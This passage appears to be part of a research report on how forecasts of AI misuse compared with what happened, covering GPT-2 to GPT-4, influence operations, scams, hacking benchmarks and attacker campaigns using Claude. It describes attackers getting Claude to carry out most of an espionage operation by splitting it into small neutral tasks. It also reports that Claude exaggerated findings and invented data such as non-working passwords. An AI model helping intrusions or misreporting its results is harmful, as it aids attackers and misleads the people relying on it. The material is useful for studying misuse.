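A test of the model alone contributes mainly to step 4, and even there it needs the kind of comparison that the MIT exercise on pandemic pathogens lacked. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found that six of the studies had incomplete analyses. They concluded that those studies were insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk, not that the studies were wrong.

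Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion about sexual images has held up well, as the tens of thousands of celebrity models on Civitai suggest. The contrast they drew with closed models has not held up well. They noted that developers of closed models can enforce limits on such images, but the many that Grok produced showed that a developer may not do so. They had themselves warned against assuming that closed models are safer.

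The low rating for finding software flaws is more out of date. It was based on the lack of known cases by February 2024 and on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would stay roughly the same. *Post-Glasswing cybersecurity projects* (2026), a LessWrong post, recalls that when Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos, many people expected open models to have advanced hacking abilities within about six months. According to the post, that forecast of ability was correct. In their later essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might upset the balance, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, though they still trust stronger defences more than restrictions on models. Step 6 was useful here because it had stated the assumption that came into question.

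The comparison also changes with every release. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers compared them with models that anyone could already download, including DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that they gave this comparison more weight than in earlier OpenAI releases because the company could do little about misuse afterwards. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risk, and that the leading open models from other companies performed comparably.

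In such a situation, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what is already available. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in marginal risk can add up to a large one. If each of ten releases raises the existing risk by 5%, the total risk rises by 63%, since 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63. To detect this, a developer would have to compare its model with the tools available in some fixed year as well as with the previous release.

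*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing alternatives. It adds that a comparison at release can't determine how much harm an open model will cause, partly because people can later weaken its safeguards by fine-tuning. It proposes that developers define in advance which changes should trigger a new comparison.

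## What misuse was expected of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and what was found?

OpenAI described the misuse it feared from GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 around the time it released them, and later published accounts of how people misused its models. These documents are the nearest thing to a track record for forecasts of misuse, although most of the forecasts and results come from OpenAI itself.

### GPT-2: talk but little action

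GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, which was unusual in 2019. OpenAI announced it that February but held back the larger versions because it feared that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abusive posts on social media. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI spread the release over nine months so that it could study the risks and others could adapt.

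Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers:

- people with few skills or resources, who might have a political motive or just be curious
- people with moderate programming skills, who could build a product such as a spam tool
- "advanced persistent threats", which are highly skilled and well-funded groups, such as state-backed ones, with long-term aims

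The team watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, and a few explicit plans, but no significant attempt to carry them out. These people seemed to know little about machine learning, and by mid-May they were discussing misuse less. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press coverage of the release. If so, OpenAI's own warning may have caused some of it, since much of the coverage was about the warning.

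They concluded that the two lower tiers were a less immediate threat than they had thought. They couldn't say the same about the top tier, which is hard to observe, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

The delay in releasing GPT-2 probably doesn't explain why so little misuse was found. Students at Brown University had built and published a similar model before the delay ended. GPT-2 also wasn't very useful for the purposes OpenAI feared, because it was still hard to get consistently convincing messages from it without a person checking them.

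Solaiman and colleagues warned that this could change, because the difficulty gave someone a reason to build an easy public interface for producing text in bulk. They pointed to an app for making deepfakes and a tool for flooding websites with traffic, both of which had let unskilled people cause harm. They called such an interface a substantial threat but said it was hard to predict when one would arrive. OpenAI opened an interface to a much stronger model seven months later.

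### GPT-3: medical spam and a fantasy game

From June 2020, OpenAI let selected developers build products on GPT-3 through its API. It reviewed their plans and limited how much text they could generate. It designed its first defences to catch the misuse that it and outside researchers expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and, later, malware from Codex, a related model for programming.

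OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Some advertised dubious medical products, and others acted out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI had not anticipated some of these uses, and had anticipated others but not how common they would be. It admitted that it had responded more slowly where it had no clear policy.

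The best-known case came from AI Dungeon, a text adventure game by Latitude in which the player types an action and the model continues the story. In 2021 Tom Simonite reported in Wired that OpenAI had found some players using the game to generate sexual scenes involving children, and had told Latitude to act. Latitude introduced a filter, which also blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Many players were angry about the false alarms and the prospect of staff reading their private stories.

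A tester could have found beforehand that GPT-3 could write such scenes. But the game gave players a private place to ask for any story they liked, and people reviewing planned uses would have thought a fantasy game much less dangerous than a tool for writing political articles. Someone who had moderated an online role-playing game would probably have predicted this misuse better than an expert on propaganda.

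OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because people who ran earlier influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then showed that the caps had little effect on how often users broke the rules. OpenAI came to believe that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater risk.

Existing benchmarks didn't help much because they often failed to reflect the misuse OpenAI saw. Some used multiple-choice questions, while real users had the model write text. Some left out erotic content, which the company had found correlated with misuse.

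The 2022 account gives no numbers for individual types of misuse, so we can't tell how rare political disinformation was. OpenAI's checks on developers may also have kept propagandists away. But the account does show that people who had studied the subject for years drew up a list of feared uses that left out things customers started doing within two years.

### GPT-4: nine predictions

Starting in August 2022, OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4. The *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model in March 2023, describes what they found in an early version with few safeguards and in the version released to the public. The table compares the card's main predictions with what happened.

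| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Propagandists could use it to write misleading content, and with a human editor it could rival human propagandists in many areas | They used OpenAI's models this way, but mostly reached few people |
| It could draft realistic phishing emails if the user supplied background on the target | Borne out |
| It would be of little help in exploiting software flaws | True of GPT-4, but not of later models |
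| It could save hours of research for someone seeking unconventional weapons | The experts did not estimate whether anyone would do this |
| It could help identify private individuals when combined with outside data | Partly borne out: users sought information about particular people |
| It probably could not yet copy itself and gather resources on its own | No known counterexample for GPT-4 |
| Over time it would affect even jobs that require years of training, such as legal work | People use language models in such jobs, but the effect on employment is disputed |
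| It would increase demand for competing products in other countries | Competitors appeared, but nobody knows how many would have appeared anyway |
| Users would trust it too much and miss its mistakes | Borne out |

The prediction about phishing was unusually precise. The experts found that GPT-4 was bad at choosing targets but good at writing to them once it had the right background. Three years later, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) described accounts, probably in China, that drafted emails inviting American officials and analysts to do paid consulting. One user uploaded screenshots of a person's LinkedIn profile and told the model to tailor the message to that person. The investigators could not establish whether anyone sent or answered the emails, so the case confirms that people used the model this way but doesn't show that it caused harm.

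Overreliance was already happening before GPT-4's release, so it was hardly a prediction. On 1 March 2023, two weeks before the release, lawyers in New York filed a court document that cited cases invented by ChatGPT, and courts have dealt with many similar filings since.

OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to estimate how its release plans would affect the race between AI companies. They expected that waiting another six months would slow the race, but this forecast can't be checked because OpenAI didn't wait.

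Most of the other predictions are about what people "could" do, so they were unlikely to turn out wrong. The omissions are more informative. None of the system card's twelve risk headings is for fraud, which comes up mainly as phishing, and the card describes nothing like the romance scams that later took up many pages of OpenAI's reports. OpenAI had warned that most of its experts had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that the way it recruited them probably favoured risks that academics and AI firms already had in mind. One of the scams it later uncovered was run from Cambodia and targeted men in Indonesia.

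### Which kinds of misuse are common?

*Generative AI Misuse* (2024), by Nahema Marchal, Rachel Xu and colleagues at Google, was the widest early survey of real cases. It covers about 200 incidents from news reports between January 2023 and March 2024, including misuse of images and audio as well as text. The most common goals were manipulating public opinion (27% of cases), making money from products or services (21%) and fraud (18%). The most common methods involved imitating real people or faking evidence.

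In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used what the systems offered without attacking the systems, and most of the misuse took little technical skill. This fits both the 2019 warning about easy interfaces and the sexual deepfakes on Civitai and X, where a convenient tool mattered more than expertise.

News reports are a skewed sample because journalists are more likely to cover a fake recording of a president than a fake product review. This may be why opinion manipulation ranks first. OpenAI's threat reports, which describe accounts the company has banned, have a different bias but give much more detail about each case.

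### Influence operations: the writing was the easy part

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A Category 1 operation stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond its starting point. By Category 3 it has reached several communities on several platforms, by Category 4 mainstream media have carried it, and by Category 5 prominent people such as politicians have responded to it. A Category 6 operation leads to a policy change or a risk of violence. Ben Nimmo devised the scale in 2020 and later became an investigator at OpenAI, so the company's use of the scale is expert but not independent.

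OpenAI's first report on such operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024), covered five campaigns. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, the report found that OpenAI's services had not meaningfully increased the campaigns' engagement or reach, and none scored above 2. All five mixed AI-written content with other material. Nimmo told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), that AI helped with volume and translation but not with the main problem of getting content to people believably. He also warned against complacency.

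A year later, in Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), he similarly said that the latest operations were largely disrupted early, before they had large audiences. The table shows ratings from OpenAI's reports since then, with those from the first report for comparison.

| Reported | Activity | Category |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations | 2 or lower |
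| February 2026 | Articles and comments defending a Russian "cult leader" arrested in Argentina | Low end of 4 |
| February 2026 | Pro-Russian articles for African news sites, under the name of an apparently invented academic | Low end of 4 |
| February 2026 | Posts for Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X | Top of 3 |
| August 2026 | Promotion of a supposed research institute in Israel | Low end of 3 |
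| October 2026 | Iranian comments on social media | 2 |
| October 2026 | Iranian articles by fake journalists | 4 |
| October 2026 | Russian campaign in Latin America | 5 |

Not every recent campaign did well. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* put a Chinese campaign on technology and tariffs in Category 1, and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) found no evidence that the Chinese campaigns it covered had reached a wider public.

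The Rybar case resembles an experiment on what makes propaganda spread. A user generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827. A test of the model would have given little reason to rate one tweet thousands of times more effective than the other, since both came from the same prompt.

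The most successful operation relied even less on the model's writing. Russian operators ran a front called the Social Research Center, which hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for (CNA, *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*). Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the center published was original research by these employees.

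Its operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Polish news outlet reported on one event, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's admirers from entering the country. According to KIOS's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), which carried NPR's report, the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write up their work for their superiors. Making fakes with AI was a minority of their work, but some of the fakes had an effect. 24 Chasa's *OpenAI* reports that a false recording about La Paz's water supply led Bolivia's government to issue a denial.

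AI helped the Iranians more. They invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors, and about a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years earlier such an operation would have struggled much more to produce English that legitimate outlets would print. The GPT-4 system card had predicted this kind of uplift.

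The same operation's comments on social media typically got likes, views and replies in single or double digits, many of them from its own accounts. The Argentinian and African operations also did better with articles in news outlets than on social media. OpenAI's original worry about long articles has therefore held up better than its 2022 shift to worrying about short posts. A cap on output length still might not have helped, because an operator can generate an article in pieces.

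### A refusal that changed little

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

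OpenAI found posts that matched the report but didn't appear to come from its models. The user's other reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that people can run on their own computers. A test of ChatGPT's refusals would have correctly predicted that it wouldn't help with this plan, but not whether the campaign would happen.

The campaign also had little effect. The most-viewed meme that investigators found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and the videos on YouTube had fewer than ten each. The operators reported that platforms removed almost 200 of their accounts in the first few days. Those removals would have limited the posts' reach regardless of who wrote them.

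### Fraud as office work

Fraudsters have used ChatGPT much as a legitimate business would. In one scheme, which OpenAI traced to Cambodia, they wrote advertisements for a fake dating agency and aimed them at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. A chatbot run through OpenAI's API posed as a flirtatious receptionist and sent the men to Telegram, where staff persuaded them to pay for a series of "missions". The fraudsters also used ChatGPT to translate between Chinese-speaking managers and Indonesian-speaking staff, check their accounts and estimate how much money they could take from each victim. A few scam workers gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

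A second group pretended to be lawyers who recovered money for victims of earlier scams. They had ChatGPT make a fake bar association card, but most often they used it to translate messages. Translation let these groups approach people whose language they didn't speak, though a tester would be very unlikely to list it as a dangerous capability.

Other reports describe variations on the same methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) covers people who automated writing fake CVs to get remote jobs. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (August 2026) describes another Cambodian network that ran romance scams, fake investments and bogus police calls. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks of all kinds, including hackers, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that they repeatedly added AI to their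 existing methods.

Nobody has measured how much money victims lost because of the model. Messages from the dating scheme suggested that its operators were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. Even a reliable total wouldn't show how much harm the model added, because romance scams are much older than AI. OpenAI thinks that how scammers reach people, for example through targeted advertisements, contributes significantly to their success however much AI they use.

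### What threat reports leave out

Some kinds of misuse are easier to detect than others, so the cases a company catches can misrepresent how common each kind is. Suppose 100 spammers and 100 state-backed groups misuse a model, and the company catches half of the spammers but only a tenth of the groups. Its records then show 50 spammers and 10 groups, so spam looks five times as common even though the true numbers are equal. The Russian operators in Latin America made themselves easier to catch by writing their internal reports with ChatGPT. More careful operators may not appear in any company's report.

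OpenAI then chooses which cases to publish, and it has reasons to emphasise those it stopped early. Four of the seven cases in its February 2026 report were influence operations, but that share reflects what the company investigates and considers newsworthy more than what people do with ChatGPT.

The highest rating can also rise just because more operations are rated. If one operation in 50 reaches Category 5, a set of five has about a 10% chance of including one, and a set of 50 has a 64% chance. The rise in OpenAI's highest rating from 2 to 5 is therefore weak evidence that operations have become more effective.

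Measures of success are unreliable too. The Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find events in Latin America that they could take credit for, and the Iranian operators used a misleading calculation to inflate their results on social media. OpenAI checked what it could against public sources. An accurate count of views still doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Researchers have to study that in persuasion experiments.

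The largest gap in the evidence is misuse of open models. OpenAI only learned that the Chinese operators were using DeepSeek and Qwen because one operator also used ChatGPT. If the operators had used only open models, investigators would have had to discover the campaign from its posts.

Some of the ratings may also be low because OpenAI expected political disinformation and built defences against it, and because social media companies had long worked to remove fake accounts. OpenAI hadn't prepared for medical spam or racist role-play, so those could grow unchecked.

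### Was the 2019 forecast wrong or early?

In 2019, OpenAI gave no dates or numbers for the misuse it feared, and it said it was unsure how to describe the risk of disinformation, so later evidence cannot strictly prove it wrong. But its fears imply separate claims about what language models would be able to do, who would use them and what the consequences would be.

The claims about ability and use were both early. GPT-2 couldn't reliably write convincing propaganda without supervision, but by 2023 GPT-4 could do so in many areas with a human editor. OpenAI published its first report on influence operations more than five years after it announced GPT-2. But OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-2, and for that decision, being five years early was close to being wrong, because the people it feared most went on to use other models.

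The claim about harm looks mostly wrong so far, at least for political propaganda. It rested on the assumption that cheap text would make influence operations much more powerful. But the Chinese effort still used hundreds of people and thousands of fake accounts, and propagandists could already get cheap text before language models by stealing it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes operators who filled their institute's website mainly by copying real academics' articles.

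Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports OpenAI's view that the October 2026 operations used largely the same methods as those before generative AI. OpenAI compared the Latin American front to a Russian group that posed as an independent news outlet in 2020. Anyone predicting in 2023 how propagandists would use GPT-4 could have learned more from that 2020 case than from another test of how well the model wrote.

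## Have tests of hacking ability foreseen how attackers use models?

Propagandists gained little from models that wrote well, because writing had never been their main difficulty. Breaking into computers depends more directly on technical skill, so a test of that skill should be a better guide to misuse. Developers have published their models' scores on hacking tests for years, and since 2025 they have also published detailed accounts of attacks that involved their models, so we can compare the scores with the attacks.

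### What the tests measure

An attacker has to find a flaw in some software and then develop an exploit, a way of using the flaw to crash the program or take it over. After getting in, the attacker usually has to move between machines to reach anything valuable. Different tests cover different parts of this work.

| Kind of test | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single challenge | Break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag" | Cybench: 40 challenges from competitions for people |
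| Finding flaws | Discover weaknesses that nobody has reported | One part of CyberGym, which uses real open-source projects |
| Exploiting flaws | Turn a known weakness into a working exploit | ExploitBench: 41 flaws in V8, a program that runs JavaScript |
| Multi-step attack | Take over a test network of several machines | The Last Ones: 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a person |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that they mostly measure exploit development. The best models already scored close to the maximum on every test it identified of finding flaws in source code. Only one of the benchmarks was explicitly about defence.

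The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a hacking test called The Last Ones. Nobody defends the test's networks, and models aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes that success on the test shows a model can attack a small, weakly defended network once someone has given it access. It leaves open whether the model could attack a well-defended one.

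### Skill as one part of the risk

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025), Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco Systems argue that scores on tests of hacking ability reveal little about risk. They start from three questions that risk analysts usually ask: what could go wrong, how often it will happen and how bad it would be. Analysts can use a benchmark to answer the first question and part of the second.

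To answer the rest, they add two groups of factors. Attackers are more likely to adopt a model if it cuts their costs, lets them attack many victims at once, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it lets more people become attackers.

One study tested chatbots as assistants to hackers, using 100 neutrally phrased technical requests of the kind an attacker might make in the middle of a job. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and got 52%, 55% and 33% right, respectively. The same models complied with only 8% to 34% of the blunt requests in HarmBench, an existing safety benchmark. A developer who tested only blunt requests would greatly overestimate how often the model refuses real attackers.

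Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, though the high compliance alone might have suggested a serious one. The chatbots sped up people who already knew what they were doing but did not let them attack far more victims, and a complete novice still couldn't have carried out a whole attack.

The rating depends on Lukošiūtė and Swanda's judgement, and their other example shows how hard it is to forecast with such a list. AI-written phishing emails are cheap, easy to produce in bulk and may be fluent enough to get past filters, so the list suggests that attackers would adopt them widely. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda saw little sign of this. The FBI recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group saw attacks drop suddenly that March, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away internet domains.

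This suggests that phishers were short of web addresses, not well-written emails. The explanation is sensible, but it came from looking at attacks, not from applying the paper's list in advance. Counts of phishing attacks are also weak evidence about adoption, since criminals could have switched to AI-written emails without launching more attacks.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda considered the objection that nobody can reliably tell which abilities will become dangerous, so testers should measure many of them as an early warning. They accepted that their own list was probably incomplete, but replied that researchers have limited time and must choose what to study. They also said that a tool that automated the work after a break-in would worry them more than chatbot advice, because it would save attackers a lot of labour and let them handle more victims. Within about six months, Anthropic reported a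 case much like this.

### What Claude 4's scores suggested

The table shows how many hacking challenges Claude Opus 4 solved, according to Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The model had 30 attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need less than 1.5 hours for an easy challenge, up to 4 hours for a medium one and much longer for a hard one.

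| Challenge | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking web applications | 11 of 11 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Breaking cryptography | 4 of 7 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 9 |
| Exploiting software on a remote server | 4 of 5 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Working out how a program functions | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Attacking a network | 1 of 1 | 1 of 3 | None set |
| Total | 23 of 29 | 5 of 15 | 3 of 14 |

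Anthropic concluded that the models "do not demonstrate catastrophically risky capabilities in the cyber domain". It had no formal threshold for hacking ability, but it said it was worried that unskilled criminals might carry out many more small attacks, or that elite groups might run many more operations at once.

Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) added in July that Opus 4 was much better than earlier models at multi-step attacks, but struggled to keep to a long plan when it met unexpected obstacles. The next version, Opus 4.1, did slightly better, solving 18 of 35 Cybench challenges compared with 16 for Opus 4, according to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*. Anthropic ran only some of its cyber tests on Opus 4.1.

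A reader of these documents in early August 2025 would have expected models to be useful assistants for fairly simple hacking, with people still doing most of the difficult work.

### What attackers did in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published the same month, described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign potentially affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped break into networks, chose which data to take, analysed victims' finances to suggest a ransom and wrote the ransom notes.

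In mid-September the company detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

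Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results.

Neither report names the version of Claude involved. The dates fit Claude 4 or 4.1, so comparing the attacks with those models' system cards is reasonable, but the match is inferred.

If this is right, Anthropic's description of its worries was a better guide to how attackers would use models than its test scores were. One of the two campaigns involved a lone criminal working at a scale that would normally take a team, and the other involved a well-resourced group running several intrusions at once. The overall conclusion also held up, because neither campaign came close to a catastrophe.

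Anthropic's reasoning about one set of tests was less accurate. It treated the nine challenges on exploiting remote software as a way to rule out danger, because it thought a model without those skills would be unlikely to run an operation alone or give experts much help. A dangerous model would probably have to solve them consistently, at a minimum. Opus 4 solved five of the nine, none of them hard, yet a few months later Claude was doing most of the work in a state-backed campaign. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available security tools, so they didn't need a model that excelled at writing exploits.

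Their software also made up for Claude's trouble with long plans by dividing the operation into small tasks, tracking progress and passing the main decisions to people. One of Anthropic's tests had come close to this arrangement. It gave the model expert-designed attack software and had it attack three networks of 25 to 50 machines. But the system card reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, without giving a score for either, so readers had little to base a forecast on.

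Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) announced on 3 October that AI had reached an "inflection point" in cybersecurity. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of Cybench challenges within ten attempts, compared with 35.9% for the model Anthropic had released in February. This apparently accurate forecast was based on more than test scores. Anthropic published it six weeks before the espionage report, but had already discovered the campaign in September, and the announcement also cited earlier attacks.

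### The more ordinary cases

OpenAI's report of October 2025 is much less alarming. It describes Russian-, Korean- and Chinese-speaking groups that used ChatGPT to write phishing emails and to write or repair code. OpenAI found no new tactics, and no evidence that its models had given these groups novel offensive capabilities. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the users mostly asked for things that a programmer or translator might also want, much like the neutral requests Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote.

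The two companies' findings don't necessarily conflict, since some of the difference may come from what each company could observe. OpenAI's users took pieces of code away and probably assembled them where OpenAI couldn't see. Claude Code carries out commands itself, so Anthropic could follow the attacks as they progressed.

A larger sample suggests that the two big campaigns were unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, and a similar share had used it to disguise code or files. Only 6.5% had used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, but these accounts had the highest average risk.

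Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 on the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may account for some of the rise. The researchers also chose accounts with enough evidence to analyse. The score measures how worrying a case looks, not whether the attack succeeded.

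Technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques an attacker used was no better a guide. The espionage group scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but some low-risk attackers used more than 30. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software the group used to link the steps together. A test of single skills would not have included that software.

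### Claude Mythos Preview

By early 2026, even forecasts of models' hacking ability were proving too low. CyberScoop reports on AISI's estimates of the longest hacking tasks that models can reliably complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length doubled every eight months. A few months later, it revised the doubling time to about five months. The first estimate implies that the length grows 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 times in a year, and the second 2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3 times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded both trends.

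Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, the first group included Microsoft, Google, Apple and JPMorgan Chase. The news alarmed banks, and those in Germany consulted the authorities about the risks.

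AISI's tests supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

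Some people doubted that the restriction was necessary, because GPT-5.5 had similar scores on several benchmarks and its release had caused no catastrophe. Epoch AI reviewed the dispute in June and found that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others had used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. When it combined all the benchmarks into one index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

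That index mostly reflects exploit development. To judge how well the model finds flaws, Epoch AI looked at what happened when companies used it. In April, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws than the 2025 level, and in May they recorded 262% more. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so the organisations were also searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid for as much searching.

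The case of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that tests of hacking ability might have foreseen how attackers use models. Several AI tools had examined curl's code before Mythos Preview did. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. A single, heavily checked program is a hard test, so this doesn't show that the model added little elsewhere. Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical advantages were mainly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious, which save people time.

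Anthropic's restriction implied that attackers with free access to such a model could do serious damage before defenders had fixed enough flaws. Nobody has tested that forecast directly, because Anthropic never gave attackers free access. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, found no hacking with Mythos or the company's Fable models. It says safeguards greatly reduce what Mythos can do in harmful cyber tasks. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days to try to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

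### What attackers did with weaker models

Attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Mythos, and still achieved more than they had in 2025. Most of the hacking operations in the report relied on AI to carry out or coordinate the attack. The method that a state-backed group pioneered in September 2025 had spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated, including individuals. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so the report doesn't show how common such attacks are.

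One operation, which Anthropic linked to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another case, a single French-speaking activist stole other people's access to AI and used it to attack European political parties and media for a month.

A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had Claude search for flaws around the clock. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. OpenAI had seen nothing like this in October 2025. Tests had given some warning by then, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in more than 33% of the CyberGym projects when given 30 attempts at each.

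Anthropic argues, however, that commentators focus too much on exploits, and that the greater risk is that AI lets attackers do every part of their work faster, against more targets and with fewer people. Mythos Preview stood out most clearly in exploit development, but scores for that ability cover only a small part of attackers' work.

### What a rise in recorded flaws means

Records of software flaws can be used to check for effects beyond one company's customers. Cisco Talos' *Patch, Track, Repeat* counted 48,196 newly recorded flaws in 2025. CyberScoop reports that the security firm VulnCheck found attackers had exploited 422 of the flaws published that year, or about 1%. The number of newly disclosed flaws rose substantially in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), amid warnings about AI systems that search for flaws on their own.

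If attackers went on exploiting about 1% of a larger total, they might seem to have gained nothing. But the number of exploited flaws is

E = N · r

where N is the number of recorded flaws and r is the share exploited. With r at 1%, E is about 480 for 48,196 flaws and about 960 for twice as many. If the share stays the same while the total doubles, attackers exploit twice as many flaws.

The count for 2026 can also grow, because attackers may not exploit some of the flaws recorded that year until later years. Cisco Talos reports that a catalogue of flaws known to be exploited gained 241 entries in 2025, up from 186 in 2024, and that 39% of the flaws added in 2025 dated from 2024 or earlier.

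In one respect, a constant share of exploited flaws would be more worrying than it looks. If AI mostly uncovered obscure flaws that no attacker would bother with, the number of known flaws would grow and the share known to be exploited would fall. If that share held steady as the number grew, either attackers would be keeping pace or investigators would be noticing more of what attackers do. The share would not measure the harm done, because one exploited flaw may affect a single company or thousands.

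Counting published exploits would be a worse measure. CIO Dive reports that their number rose by 16.5% in 2025, largely because people used AI to write demonstration code, but much of that code didn't work.

### Why hasn't there been more damage?

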